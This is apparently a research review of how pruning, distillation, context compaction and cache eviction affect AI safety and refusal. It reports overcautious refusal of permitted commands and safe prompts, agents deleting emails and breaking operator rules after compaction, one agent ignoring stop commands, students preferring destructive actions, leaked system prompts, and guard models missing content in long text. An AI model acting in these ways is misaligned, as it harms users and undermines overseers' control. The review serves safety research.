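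Some heavily pruned models mostly stopped acting. The unpruned Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of commands it could have carried out. With half of the model pruned, it refused 56.2% under a depth-pruning method and 80.8% under a width-pruning method. The width-pruned model also withheld action on 99.9% of impossible requests, so it would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that used only impossible requests.

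These refusals concern impossible commands, such as dimming a lamp that doesn't exist, and are not direct evidence of how models handle harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rejecting a command is easier for a model than naming the right device and value. If so, a damaged model should default to whatever short, safe reply it learned in its last round of training. This would reconcile the result with Dhoka and colleagues' finding, since they measured the loss of refusals before healing, whereas every smart-home model had been retrained.

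The mixture-of-experts model tolerated far more pruning. Removing 70% of its experts cut it from 35 billion parameters to about 12.5 billion and changed accuracy by only −0.37%, which was not statistically significant. Its individual answers were less stable than its average accuracy. On one of the three test sets, 14.1% of requests switched between success and failure at some point in the series, as did 33.7% of the requests that were only partly possible. Part of this switching is ordinary instability, because the unpruned model's results also varied on 18.4% of the partly possible requests across three runs with random sampling.

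### Refusal at increasing sparsity

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest series of results on harmful requests. The team applied the pruning method Wanda at four levels to LLaVA-v1.6-13B, an image-and-text model, and tested it on 420 harmful inputs. A second model judged whether each reply refused and whether it made sense. The last column is calculated from the others.

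| Sparsity | Coherent refusals | Coherent harmful replies | Incoherent replies | Refusals among coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0.0% | 39% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 61.6% | 1.4% | 38% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 62.3% | 2.1% | 36% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 64.4% | 3.8% | 33% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 22.0% | 28% |

The sharp transition that Elluru and colleagues see between 30% and 50% pruning is in the coherence of the replies. Among coherent replies, refusals declined gradually across the whole range, and no faster at the end. The share of all replies that were both coherent and harmful fell at 50%, because more replies had become nonsense. The model was also a weak starting point for a safety test, since it complied with 61% of harmful inputs before any pruning.

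Toxicity scores can be distorted in the same way. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 and Tülu 2 models with four pruning methods at six levels from 10% to 60%. Perplexity rose sharply at 50%, while measured toxicity and disrespect fell. Under magnitude pruning, both scores fell nearly to zero because the classifiers rated gibberish as harmless. On BBQ, where the models had to choose an answer, accuracy dropped and bias increased as more parameters were removed.

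### Can a little pruning make a model safer?

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, reported that moderate pruning can make chat models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They used Wanda to remove 10, 20 or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three seven-billion-parameter chat models, without retraining the models afterwards. They then tested the models on 225 harmful tasks combined with ten jailbreaks. Llama 2's refusals increased with pruning up to 20%, by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm, but fell below their original level at 30%. Vicuna also improved up to 20%, while Mistral, the least safe of the three, hardly changed.

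Hasan and colleagues attribute the gain in jailbreak resistance to sharper attention, which makes the pruned model less easily distracted by the story surrounding a harmful request. A loss of ability can't explain the gain, because they counted a jailbreak as successful even when the model tried to carry out the task and failed.

Their other tests support the pattern only weakly. When they put AdvBench requests into the same jailbreaks, Llama 2's refusals barely changed, from 5,699 of 5,720 before pruning to 5,706 at 20% sparsity and 5,695 at 30%. Against GCG, an automated attack, resistance peaked at 30% instead. The attack succeeded on none of ten requests at that level, but on four or five of ten at 0, 10, 20 and 40%. With only ten requests at each of the five levels, one good result could easily be luck.

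*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) describes a similar rise and fall in the consistency of answers. Qwen3-0.6B gave the same answer 23.8% of the time before pruning and 55.9% of the time at 32% sparsity, but its consistency declined beyond 45% sparsity. However, the same pruned model became less consistent on a separate set of factual questions, and consistency doesn't measure refusal.

### Choosing weights for their effect on safety

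*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately removes weights to make a model safer, whereas ordinary pruning affects safety by accident. The method scores each weight by how active it is when the model writes unsafe replies, compared with safe ones, and removes about 3% of the model in small steps. In Mistral-7B, this cut unsafe replies from 22.8% to 1.2%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and the score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13. Part of the safety gain therefore comes from refusing more requests of all kinds. Two larger Mistral models showed a milder form of the same trade-off.

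The damage depends on the pruning steps as well as how many parameters are removed in total. Removing 3% uniformly in one pass left 11.2% of replies unsafe and cut usefulness to 2.70. Sparsity alone is therefore a poor guide to damage, as bit width was for quantized weights.

*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) cites several studies in which pruning 1 to 5% of neurons, chosen for their role in safety, badly weakened refusal with little effect on general ability. As a defence, it proposes pruning such neurons gradually and retraining the model each time, so that refusal comes to depend on more of the network.

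Protecting the relevant parts during ordinary pruning seems to help too. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that when 30% of Llama-2-7B-Chat was pruned, it failed to refuse 21.6% of the time with such protection and 35.3% without it. But Elluru and colleagues found no special group of components to protect. When they pruned the 30 components that seemed most important for refusal, LLaVA gave coherent refusals 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% after pruning random components. These findings may differ because of scale, since a few crucial weights can be spread across many attention heads and layers.

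### Does refusal have its own threshold?

No pruning study in this report measures both safety and capability on the same pruned models, at closely spaced pruning levels, until both fail. Those measurements would be needed to separate a safety threshold from a capability threshold.

| Study | Pruning levels | Refusal of harmful requests | Capability on the same builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 10, 20, 30% | Yes | Yes, but it never collapses |
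| Elluru and colleagues | 10, 20, 30, 50% | Yes | Only whether replies make sense |
| Dhoka and colleagues | One main cut per model | Yes | Yes |
| Xu, Gupta and colleagues | Six, from 10 to 60% | No, bias and toxicity | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five for dense models | No, household commands | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | One layer at a time | No | Yes |

The evidence is partial and mixed on whether pruning weakens refusal before other capabilities. At 30% sparsity, Hasan and colleagues' Llama 2 refused fewer jailbreaks than the original, although its perplexity had risen by less than 5% and its MMLU score had fallen by little more than a point. Its mathematics score, however, had already dropped from 19.7% to 15.5%. In the depth-pruned small models, function calling and mathematics failed before refusal did. The order may depend mostly on which capability is compared with refusal.

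Running Shi and colleagues' procedure on harmful requests could settle whether refusal fails at a threshold under depth pruning. There is some reason to expect that it does, because refusal also takes shape partway through the network. In the unpruned LLaVA, the probability of refusal words after a harmful input is 0.05% at layer 12, 1.4% at layer 16 and 19.6% by layer 37. If refusal forms later than the answers to ordinary questions, removing layers should break it before it breaks those answers.

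## What happens when a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one?

In distillation, developers further train a student model, usually a smaller one with its own weights, on the output of a teacher model. A pruned model instead keeps most of the weights that its developer trained for refusal. Healing after pruning is a mild form of distillation, because the pruned model learns from text that its unpruned original wrote. The behaviors a student keeps depend on its training data as well as its size, so it may fail to refuse because nothing in that data taught it to.

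### Learning from answers and from probabilities

In the simpler method, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student learns to predict those answers token by token. This needs only the teacher's text, so it works even when a company sells access to the teacher without revealing the token probabilities.

The other method also uses the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Suppose the teacher gives 60% to a token that begins a refusal and 40% to one that begins compliance. A single answer includes only one of those tokens, so the student can't learn from it that the choice was close. The probabilities can teach the student which option the teacher prefers and by how much, but only for the kinds of request in the training data.

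The two methods can be combined. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, give them equal weight. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the loss at each token is

loss = ½ · [ −log q(correct token) ] + ½ · Σᵥ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

The second term is the KL divergence between teacher and student. A low value means the student imitates its teacher well on the training text, which may contain no harmful requests.

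### More useful and more compliant

Budathoki and colleagues trained three small chat models, the students, on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. Each student learned from a larger model in the same family and had already learned to refuse before the experiment. The researchers formatted the training text either as plain text or with the model's chat template, which marks where each turn begins. They tested every student with the chat template.

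The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on four test sets. Usefulness is the overlap between the student's answers and reference answers, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Student and training | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 3.0% | 7.3% | 26.7% | 12.2% | 19.8 |
| Plain text | 3.1% | 6.0% | 27.4% | 29.8% | 24.8 |
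| Chat template | 5.0% | 8.8% | 30.9% | 39.8% | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, before | 0.0% | 1.5% | 16.0% | 11.6% | 22.4 |
| Plain text | 0.0% | 1.5% | 19.2% | 14.3% | 23.6 |
| Chat template | 4.0% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 19.6% | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before | 0.0% | 2.8% | 36.3% | 17.7% | 22.5 |
| Plain text | 1.1% | 3.3% | 34.9% | 17.8% | 24.0 |
| Chat template | 5.9% | 11.0% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 29.0 |

With the chat template, usefulness and harmful compliance rose together in every model and on every test set, so an operator who checked only usefulness would have seen an improvement. The size of the safety loss depended heavily on the test. Gemma lost 35 points on SORRY-Bench and 8 on HarmBench, while Llama lost 4 on SORRY-Bench and 28 on HarmBench.

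More training on harmless conversations was often enough to weaken refusal, even without a teacher. When Budathoki and colleagues trained Qwen on the same answers without a teacher, again with the chat template, its HarmBench rate was 31.9%, about the same as with one. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate without a teacher was 53.2%. Llama was the exception, with a HarmBench rate of 22.5% without a teacher and 39.8% with one.

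Plain-text training looks much safer in the table partly because the test used a different format from the training. When the researchers tested Gemma on plain text, its SORRY-Bench rate rose from 19.9% before distillation to 41.0% after plain-text training. On HarmBench, the plain-text student complied 34.8% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the chat-template student. Plain-text training therefore seems to move some of the damage into a format that ordinary chat users don't see.

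In Budathoki and colleagues' comparison, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate rose by 35 points when teacher and student both used the chat template, but by 2 when only the student used it and by 1 when only the teacher did. This suggests that the damage comes more from a match between the two templates than from the student's template, which they consider the main cause.

They also varied the share of training examples that used the chat template. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 19.2% with none, 38.9% with half, 44.4% with four fifths and 51.4% with all. Usefulness had almost reached its maximum at one half, so adding more chat examples increased harmful compliance but barely improved usefulness. The decline in safety has no visible threshold, although they tested no shares between none and half.

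A check of the model's internals would not have caught every loss of safety. The HarmBench rate of the Llama student trained on plain text more than doubled, even though its refusal direction barely changed (a cosine similarity of 0.97) and separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better than before.

### Learning to refuse from a safe teacher

Adding refusals to the training data can make the smaller model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages. They trained three chat models on the replies and tested them on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages absent from the training data. o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

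| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only | Mathematics before | Mathematics after (all replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

Gemma's unsafe answers more than quadrupled. Qwen's increase was small but consistent, and Llama's was not statistically significant across repeated training runs. A capability test would have given some warning in this experiment, because accuracy on school mathematics fell in all three models.

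Much of the damage came from replies that were not simple refusals. A model classified 57% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, such as careful discussions of controversial history or partial participation in a risky role-play. A student can learn to engage as these boundary replies do without learning the judgement that kept them safe. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before this training. Their tests don't show whether these students also began to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

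Some of Qwen's increase in unsafe answers probably reflects better language skills. Before training, 87% of its answers in Swahili were nonsensical or irrelevant. Training reduced that share by about 10%, and unsafe answers rose correspondingly.

### Weakening the teacher step by step

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, come closest to a dose-response curve. They weakened a teacher's refusals by controlled amounts and measured how much of the weakness reached students that saw only harmless text. While the teacher wrote its answers, they subtracted a multiple k of its refusal direction v from the residual stream h in eight layers:

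h′ = h − k · v

The students started as unmodified copies of the teacher, so they were the same size. One student learned from the normal teacher and five from increasingly weakened versions, all using their teachers' answers to the same harmless prompts. The table shows the share of 100 JailbreakBench requests that got an unsafe answer.

| Strength k | Llama-2-7B teacher | Llama-2-7B student | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student |
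|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The Llama curve is flat and then jumps. Its students stayed between 1% and 5% until the teacher complied with 45% of requests, and reached 25% at the next step. The Qwen curve has no flat part after the first small step and climbs faster as k grows. König and colleagues summarise the amount passed on as a transfer ratio:

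transfer ratio = (rise in the student's unsafe answers) / (rise in the teacher's unsafe answers)

At the strongest setting, this is (33 − 2) / (97 − 1) = 0.32 for Llama and (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61 for Qwen.

The margin model would produce both curves if the weakened teacher's text moved all the student's margins towards compliance, and if Llama's margins were uniformly wide while Qwen's varied a lot. König and colleagues similarly credit Llama's stronger safety training, but they did not measure margins.

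The Llama jump is weaker evidence of a threshold than it looks. The teacher's own rate leapt from 45% to 94% at the same step, with no measurement in between, and even the worst Llama student still gave safe answers to two thirds of the requests. There was also only one student per setting, and training runs can differ a great deal. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained three students with different random seeds from a teacher that preferred to delete things. The students chose a destructive action first in anywhere from 8.8% to 59.8% of ambiguous tasks. (The amount of training data left after filtering differed between the runs as well.)

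Dang and colleagues had removed every example that mentioned deletion or anything similar, so inspecting the data would not have revealed the problem. After distillation, the average rate rose from 1.2% to 35.5% in an 8-billion-parameter student, from 3.8% to 33.1% at 14 billion parameters, and from 6.6% to 22.8% at 32 billion. The effect shrinks with size, but the comparison across sizes is loose because the smallest model is a Llama and the other two are Qwen models running in 4 bits.

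Such preferences can also pass between model families. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made one teacher more willing to accept harm to people in business decisions and another less willing. Both teachers then answered ordinary science questions, and students trained on their correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful option in 31% of test scenarios after learning from the first teacher and 59% after learning from the second. The two students' accuracy on unseen science questions differed little, at 57.9% and 56.0%. Their refusal rates for directly harmful requests didn't differ consistently either.

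The two teachers would have chosen differently for about 2% of the tokens in the answers. Leaving these tokens out of training narrowed the gap between the Qwen students from 28 points to 20, with little effect on accuracy. It narrowed the gap between two students based on Granite, an IBM model, from 23 points to under 10.

Repeated distillation might produce sharper effects. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) applies a method from physics to a chain of student models, each trained on the one before. It predicts that the ability to tell hazardous requests from harmless ones may fade along the chain, remain stable or survive only above a threshold. These predictions are theoretical, and König and colleagues trained only one generation of students.

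### Released reasoning models of several sizes

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six students with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested all seven models on 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT set. R1 gave safe responses to 84.7% of them. The students, from smallest to largest, gave safe responses to 19.2%, 36.4%, 46.6%, 42.8%, 50.5% and 55.3%. Larger students were mostly safer, without a sudden change at any size.

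The students also started from different kinds of model. According to Jiang and colleagues, the two smallest started from specialised mathematics models, and the next three from general models without chat training. Only the 70-billion-parameter student started from a chat model that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. It was less safe than that chat model after distillation, so in this case distillation removed some existing safety.

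Most of the others may not have been safe to begin with. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on about 800,000 samples from R1. DeepSeek also trained R1 with a safety reward model, built from 106,000 labelled prompts, but documents no such training for the students. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared 32 open models under attack and found that the R1 students were among the three most vulnerable families. They conclude that training data and methods matter more than scale.

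### Is it size or missing safety data?

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this question. It further trained five of the R1 students on 1,000 harmful requests paired with carefully reasoned safe replies. R1 wrote the replies after being shown a safety policy, so the students' own teacher could supply the examples they lacked. The table gives the average share of safe responses on four test sets.

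| Parameters | Ordinary chat model | R1 student | R1 student after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 81.6% | 35.8% | 90.3% |
| 7 billion | 80.7% | 45.4% | 93.3% |
| 8 billion | 85.0% | 55.7% | 94.6% |
| 14 billion | 86.5% | 64.5% | 95.6% |
| 32 billion | 88.0% | 68.4% | 96.1% |

Among student models without safety training, the largest is 33 points safer than the smallest. Safety training narrows this gap to 6 points, about the same as among ordinary chat models. The smallest student with safety training is 22 points safer than the largest without it. Most of the gap between sizes therefore comes from missing safety data, which hurts small models more. With safety training, reasoning scores fell by at most three points and rose slightly in the largest model.

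These tests contain only harmful requests, however, so they don't measure over-refusal. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained the same five students on 15,000 safety examples from R1. Afterwards, every student had a harm score of zero on StrongREJECT. But the 7-billion-parameter student fully refused 98.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 88.8% of its safe ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The 8-billion-parameter student fully refused 87.0% of the unsafe prompts and 35.6% of the safe ones, and the largest student fully refused 81.0% and 18.8%.

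Between 7 and 8 billion parameters, the models get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The starting models also change at that point, from Qwen mathematics models to a general Llama model, which is a more plausible cause of the improvement than a size threshold.

Whether larger students are safer depends on the test. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found that, before safety training, larger students were less harmful on StrongREJECT but refused fewer harmful requests from real conversations, with the refusal rate falling from 78.2% in the smallest to 49.6% in the largest. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a Chinese test of recognising risky content, two of the smaller students scored higher than chat models of the same size, while the three largest scored 5 to 10 points lower. On other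 safety properties, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled reasoning models showed more stereotyping than ordinary chat models but leaked private information less often.

No study here isolates a size threshold. That would require students from one model family that share the same starting training, teacher and data, and differ only in their number of parameters. Larger reward models flipped fewer decisions when quantized, which gives some reason to expect larger students to be more robust. But the multilingual experiment shows that other differences can outweigh size. Unsafe answers rose by 8.4 points in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by only 1.4 points in the smaller but newer Llama 3.

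## What happens when an agent's context is cut or summarised?

Compaction, which cuts or summarises an agent's context, changes what the model reads. Unlike quantization, pruning and distillation, it doesn't change the model itself, so the refusals learned in training stay in the weights. But it can remove rules that exist only in the conversation, such as an instruction to ask before deleting anything.

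### How a rule disappears

An agent is a language model working in a loop: it calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. Every result lengthens its context, and a long task can produce several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models accept. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even below that limit, a longer context takes more computation to process and makes the relevant details harder to find.

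The program that runs the agent therefore counts tokens after each turn. Near the limit, it usually has the model summarise the work so far, discards the conversation and starts again from the summary. Some programs instead keep only the most recent turns. A rule the user stated once, at the start, survives only if the summary includes it. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a rule left out of one is normally absent from all later ones.

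This reportedly happened to Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research. In February 2026, Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails to delete but to do nothing until told. By Yue's own account, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent ignored repeated commands to stop, and Yue had to shut it down from the computer it ran on.

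Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it was prompted to continue but not given permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%) and 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it (37%). Even with the rule restated after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

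The comparison is imperfect because the prompt to continue came only after compaction. A second study gave agents the same request with and without compaction.

### The Governance Decay experiments

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) uses nine tasks with the same structure. An early message states a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of ordinary work, the agent receives a request that it can't fulfil without breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's tool call directly, for example by reading the recipient's address. Each of seven models did every task three times under each condition, so each percentage below is based on 27 runs.

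| Model | Violations, no rule stated | Violations, rule in full context | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The averages combine runs in which the agent kept its rule with runs in which it lost the rule completely. A judge model checked 405 compacted contexts from five of the models, including some from tests in which planted text encouraged the loss of the rule. The 90 runs that kept the rule had no violations, while the 315 that lost it had a violation rate of 38%. That rate was below 100% because an agent without the rule may still behave cautiously.

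The average across agents can still change smoothly. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The shorter limit mainly increased the number of agents that had lost their rule, rather than making each agent slightly less obedient.

DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule more often after compaction than when nobody had stated it. DeepSeek broke it in 16 of 27 runs after compaction and in 10 of 27 when nobody had stated it, so its difference could be due to chance. Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule against it.

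There is stronger evidence that the missing rule causes the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was in its context, even when the context was long and uncompressed. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary. GLM's good result in the table therefore reflects the summaries it writes. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. The acting model also matters, because with DeepSeek's summaries the violation rate was 93% for DeepSeek and 33% for Claude. Chen therefore goes too far in concluding that violations depend on the model that writes the summary and not on the one that acts.

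Compaction mostly affected rules that a model could not have learned in training. Violations of company policies, such as a spending limit or an approved server region, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of prohibitions that models tend to observe anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by an average of 6 points. A standard test of harmful requests would therefore miss most of the increase.

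The losses accumulate, with violations reaching 78% after four rounds of compaction. The violation rate also depends on the method. Keeping only recent turns led to violations in 38% of runs, while a method that always kept the oldest turn led to none.

Chen's remedy, called constraint pinning, stores the rules outside the conversation and adds them back word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models and took about 47 tokens. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule stayed in the full context, so pinning did not make them overcautious. Pinning works only for rules that the program can extract as text, and a message that falsely claims the operator's authority can still override a pinned rule. In Chen's tests, such messages produced violations in 17% of runs, or 10% when the pinned text included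 a warning that conversation could not override it.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar remedy, in which a small model reads each user message and keeps a separate list of constraints. The list retained more than 90% of constraints, compared with an average of only 17% in the summaries they tested. Compliance in a two-option test rose from about 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

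### What remains after ten summaries

Long tasks can involve dozens of compactions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026), Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues tracked three rules through such tasks. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs without copying them, without using the internet, and submitting only original work. The first message stated the rules once, and the summarisation prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

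If every summary lost one third of the rules that remained, the share left after ten would be

(2/3)¹⁰ = 1.7%

If every summary lost the same share of the remaining rules as the first did (31%), only 2.6% of the rules would be left after ten summaries. The tenth summary still contained an average of 1.07 of the three rules, or 36%, so the rules that survive the early summaries must be harder to lose than the average rule.

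This may have more to do with the models than with the rules. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing 0.51 rules on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Suppose that half of all runs use a model that loses 60% of its remaining rules at each summary, and half use one that loses 3%. The first summary would lose 31.5% of the rules on average, and 37% would remain after ten, nearly all of them in runs with the second model. A mix of two very different kinds of agent can therefore produce an average close to the measured one.

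Part of the apparent decline also comes from a change in the mix of models along the curve. At the lowest token limit, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus about 5 times, so later points on the curve come mostly from the GPT models.

### Why benchmark scores hardly move

Losing these rules had little effect on the agents' task scores. Salle and colleagues varied the point at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. In these benchmarks the goal is fixed and the work is saved in files, so an agent can recover most of what a summary omits by rereading them, though it can't recover a deleted instruction that way. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, whose score on replicating research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction came early.

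A stricter score gives zero to any run that breaks a rule. This score was 0.03 below the average for each task in runs with no compaction and 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions, while the ordinary score stayed level. However, runs with many compactions are also longer, which gives an agent more time to break a rule.

A more direct test found only weak evidence that missing rules caused the violations. After a summary that had dropped a rule, the agent broke that rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases, compared with 0.3% when the summary had kept it. With only 26 violations in total, the difference could easily be chance. Most of Claude Opus's violations came before its first compaction. These results are compatible with Chen's much higher rates. An agent that has lost a rule can work for a long time without doing anything the rule forbids, but every run in Chen's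 test ends with a request that breaks the rule.

In real coding sessions, too, the instructions that summaries lose are often not recorded in files. Salle and colleagues examined 269 user constraints from 44 sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the constraints on what to build, but 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. Overall they kept 81%, far more than the 17% that Wang and colleagues found. Differences between the tests probably explain some of that gap, since Wang and colleagues inserted most of their constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens, often stitched together from separate conversations. They also found that summaries kept a smaller share of constraints as the history grew from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same length, so each had to cover ten times as much text.

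Averages can hide unreliable task performance as well. Min and colleagues ran an agent twice on each of 147 tasks involving everyday apps. As they shrank the context, the average success rate fell, and the gap between the number of tasks solved at least once and the number solved both times widened. The agent began to solve some tasks only some of the time that it had previously solved reliably, a change that running each task once cannot reveal.

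### Deleting tokens from the cache

Unlike rounding, cache eviction also shortens the context, but it removes individual tokens, so a rule can lose some of its words and keep others. One method keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, while others keep the tokens that have received the most attention.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* tested how compression affects a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to a model. Each test prompt began with an instruction to keep the prompt confidential, followed by an instruction about how to answer. With some eviction methods, which delete parts of the cached context, the two models tested kept following the second instruction but increasingly revealed the prompt when asked. At very high compression, the leaks declined because the models no longer had enough of the prompt to repeat. The danger is therefore greatest at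 intermediate compression, when a model no longer follows the confidentiality rule but still has the text it protects.

The eviction methods had deleted more of the first instruction than of the second. Reversing the order shifted much of the damage to the instruction about how to answer. The proposed remedy, fair eviction, keeps the same share of each instruction:

(tokens kept from A) / (length of A) = (tokens kept from B) / (length of B)

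One way to compress the cache is to keep the same fraction of each part of the prompt. If a 60-token rule and a 140-token task description must fit into 100 cache places, the rule gets 30 and the task description 70. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* reports that this approach substantially improved the method that keeps only the first and latest tokens, but hardly helped one of the attention-based methods.

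Cache eviction seems to affect trained refusal less than it affects instructions. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, kept 30% of the cache of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model after a long stretch of filler text. Refusals fell from 98% to 80.5% when counted by typical phrases, but a trained classifier still counted 99.5% of replies as refusals. The model still declined, but in less standard words, and a human annotator agreed with the classifier on 53 of 56 disputed replies. On a second set of harmful requests, the classifier found a small drop in refusals, from 97% to 92.5%.

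Harder tests show larger effects. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) found that a Llama model complied more often with adversarially worded harmful requests when it kept a quarter of its tokens. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) warns that the average loss can be small even when the loss on some requests is large. In its tests on a Llama model, keeping 75% of the cache met a reliability target on one long-context benchmark, but no compressed setting did so on another.

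### When the context is too full

Keeping the whole conversation doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can stop following a rule that is still in its context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that as a conversation grows, agents become less likely to follow instructions not to do something but keep following instructions to do something. One possible reason is that obeying a prohibition leaves no examples in the conversation for the model to imitate, as obeying a positive instruction does. Gamage attributes the decline mainly to text added after the rule, which competes with it for the model's attention.

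The effect of dilution is clearest in guard models, which screen text for harmful content. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and measured how many the guards detected. The average row below is calculated from 13 guard models' results, using the stricter setting for any model with two.

| Total length in words | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
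|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 guards | 76% | 64% | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 85% | 80% | 69% | 28% | 18% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |

The average declines steadily, but some guards fail much more suddenly. WildGuard loses most of its detection between about 1,000 and 4,000 words, and Qwen3Guard-Stream between 4,000 and 16,000. Their average looks smooth because they fail at different lengths. At the greatest length, 40% of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable, so some of its failures there are formatting errors. WildGuard was also the judge in Xu and colleagues' cache study, but the replies it labelled were at most 256 tokens long.

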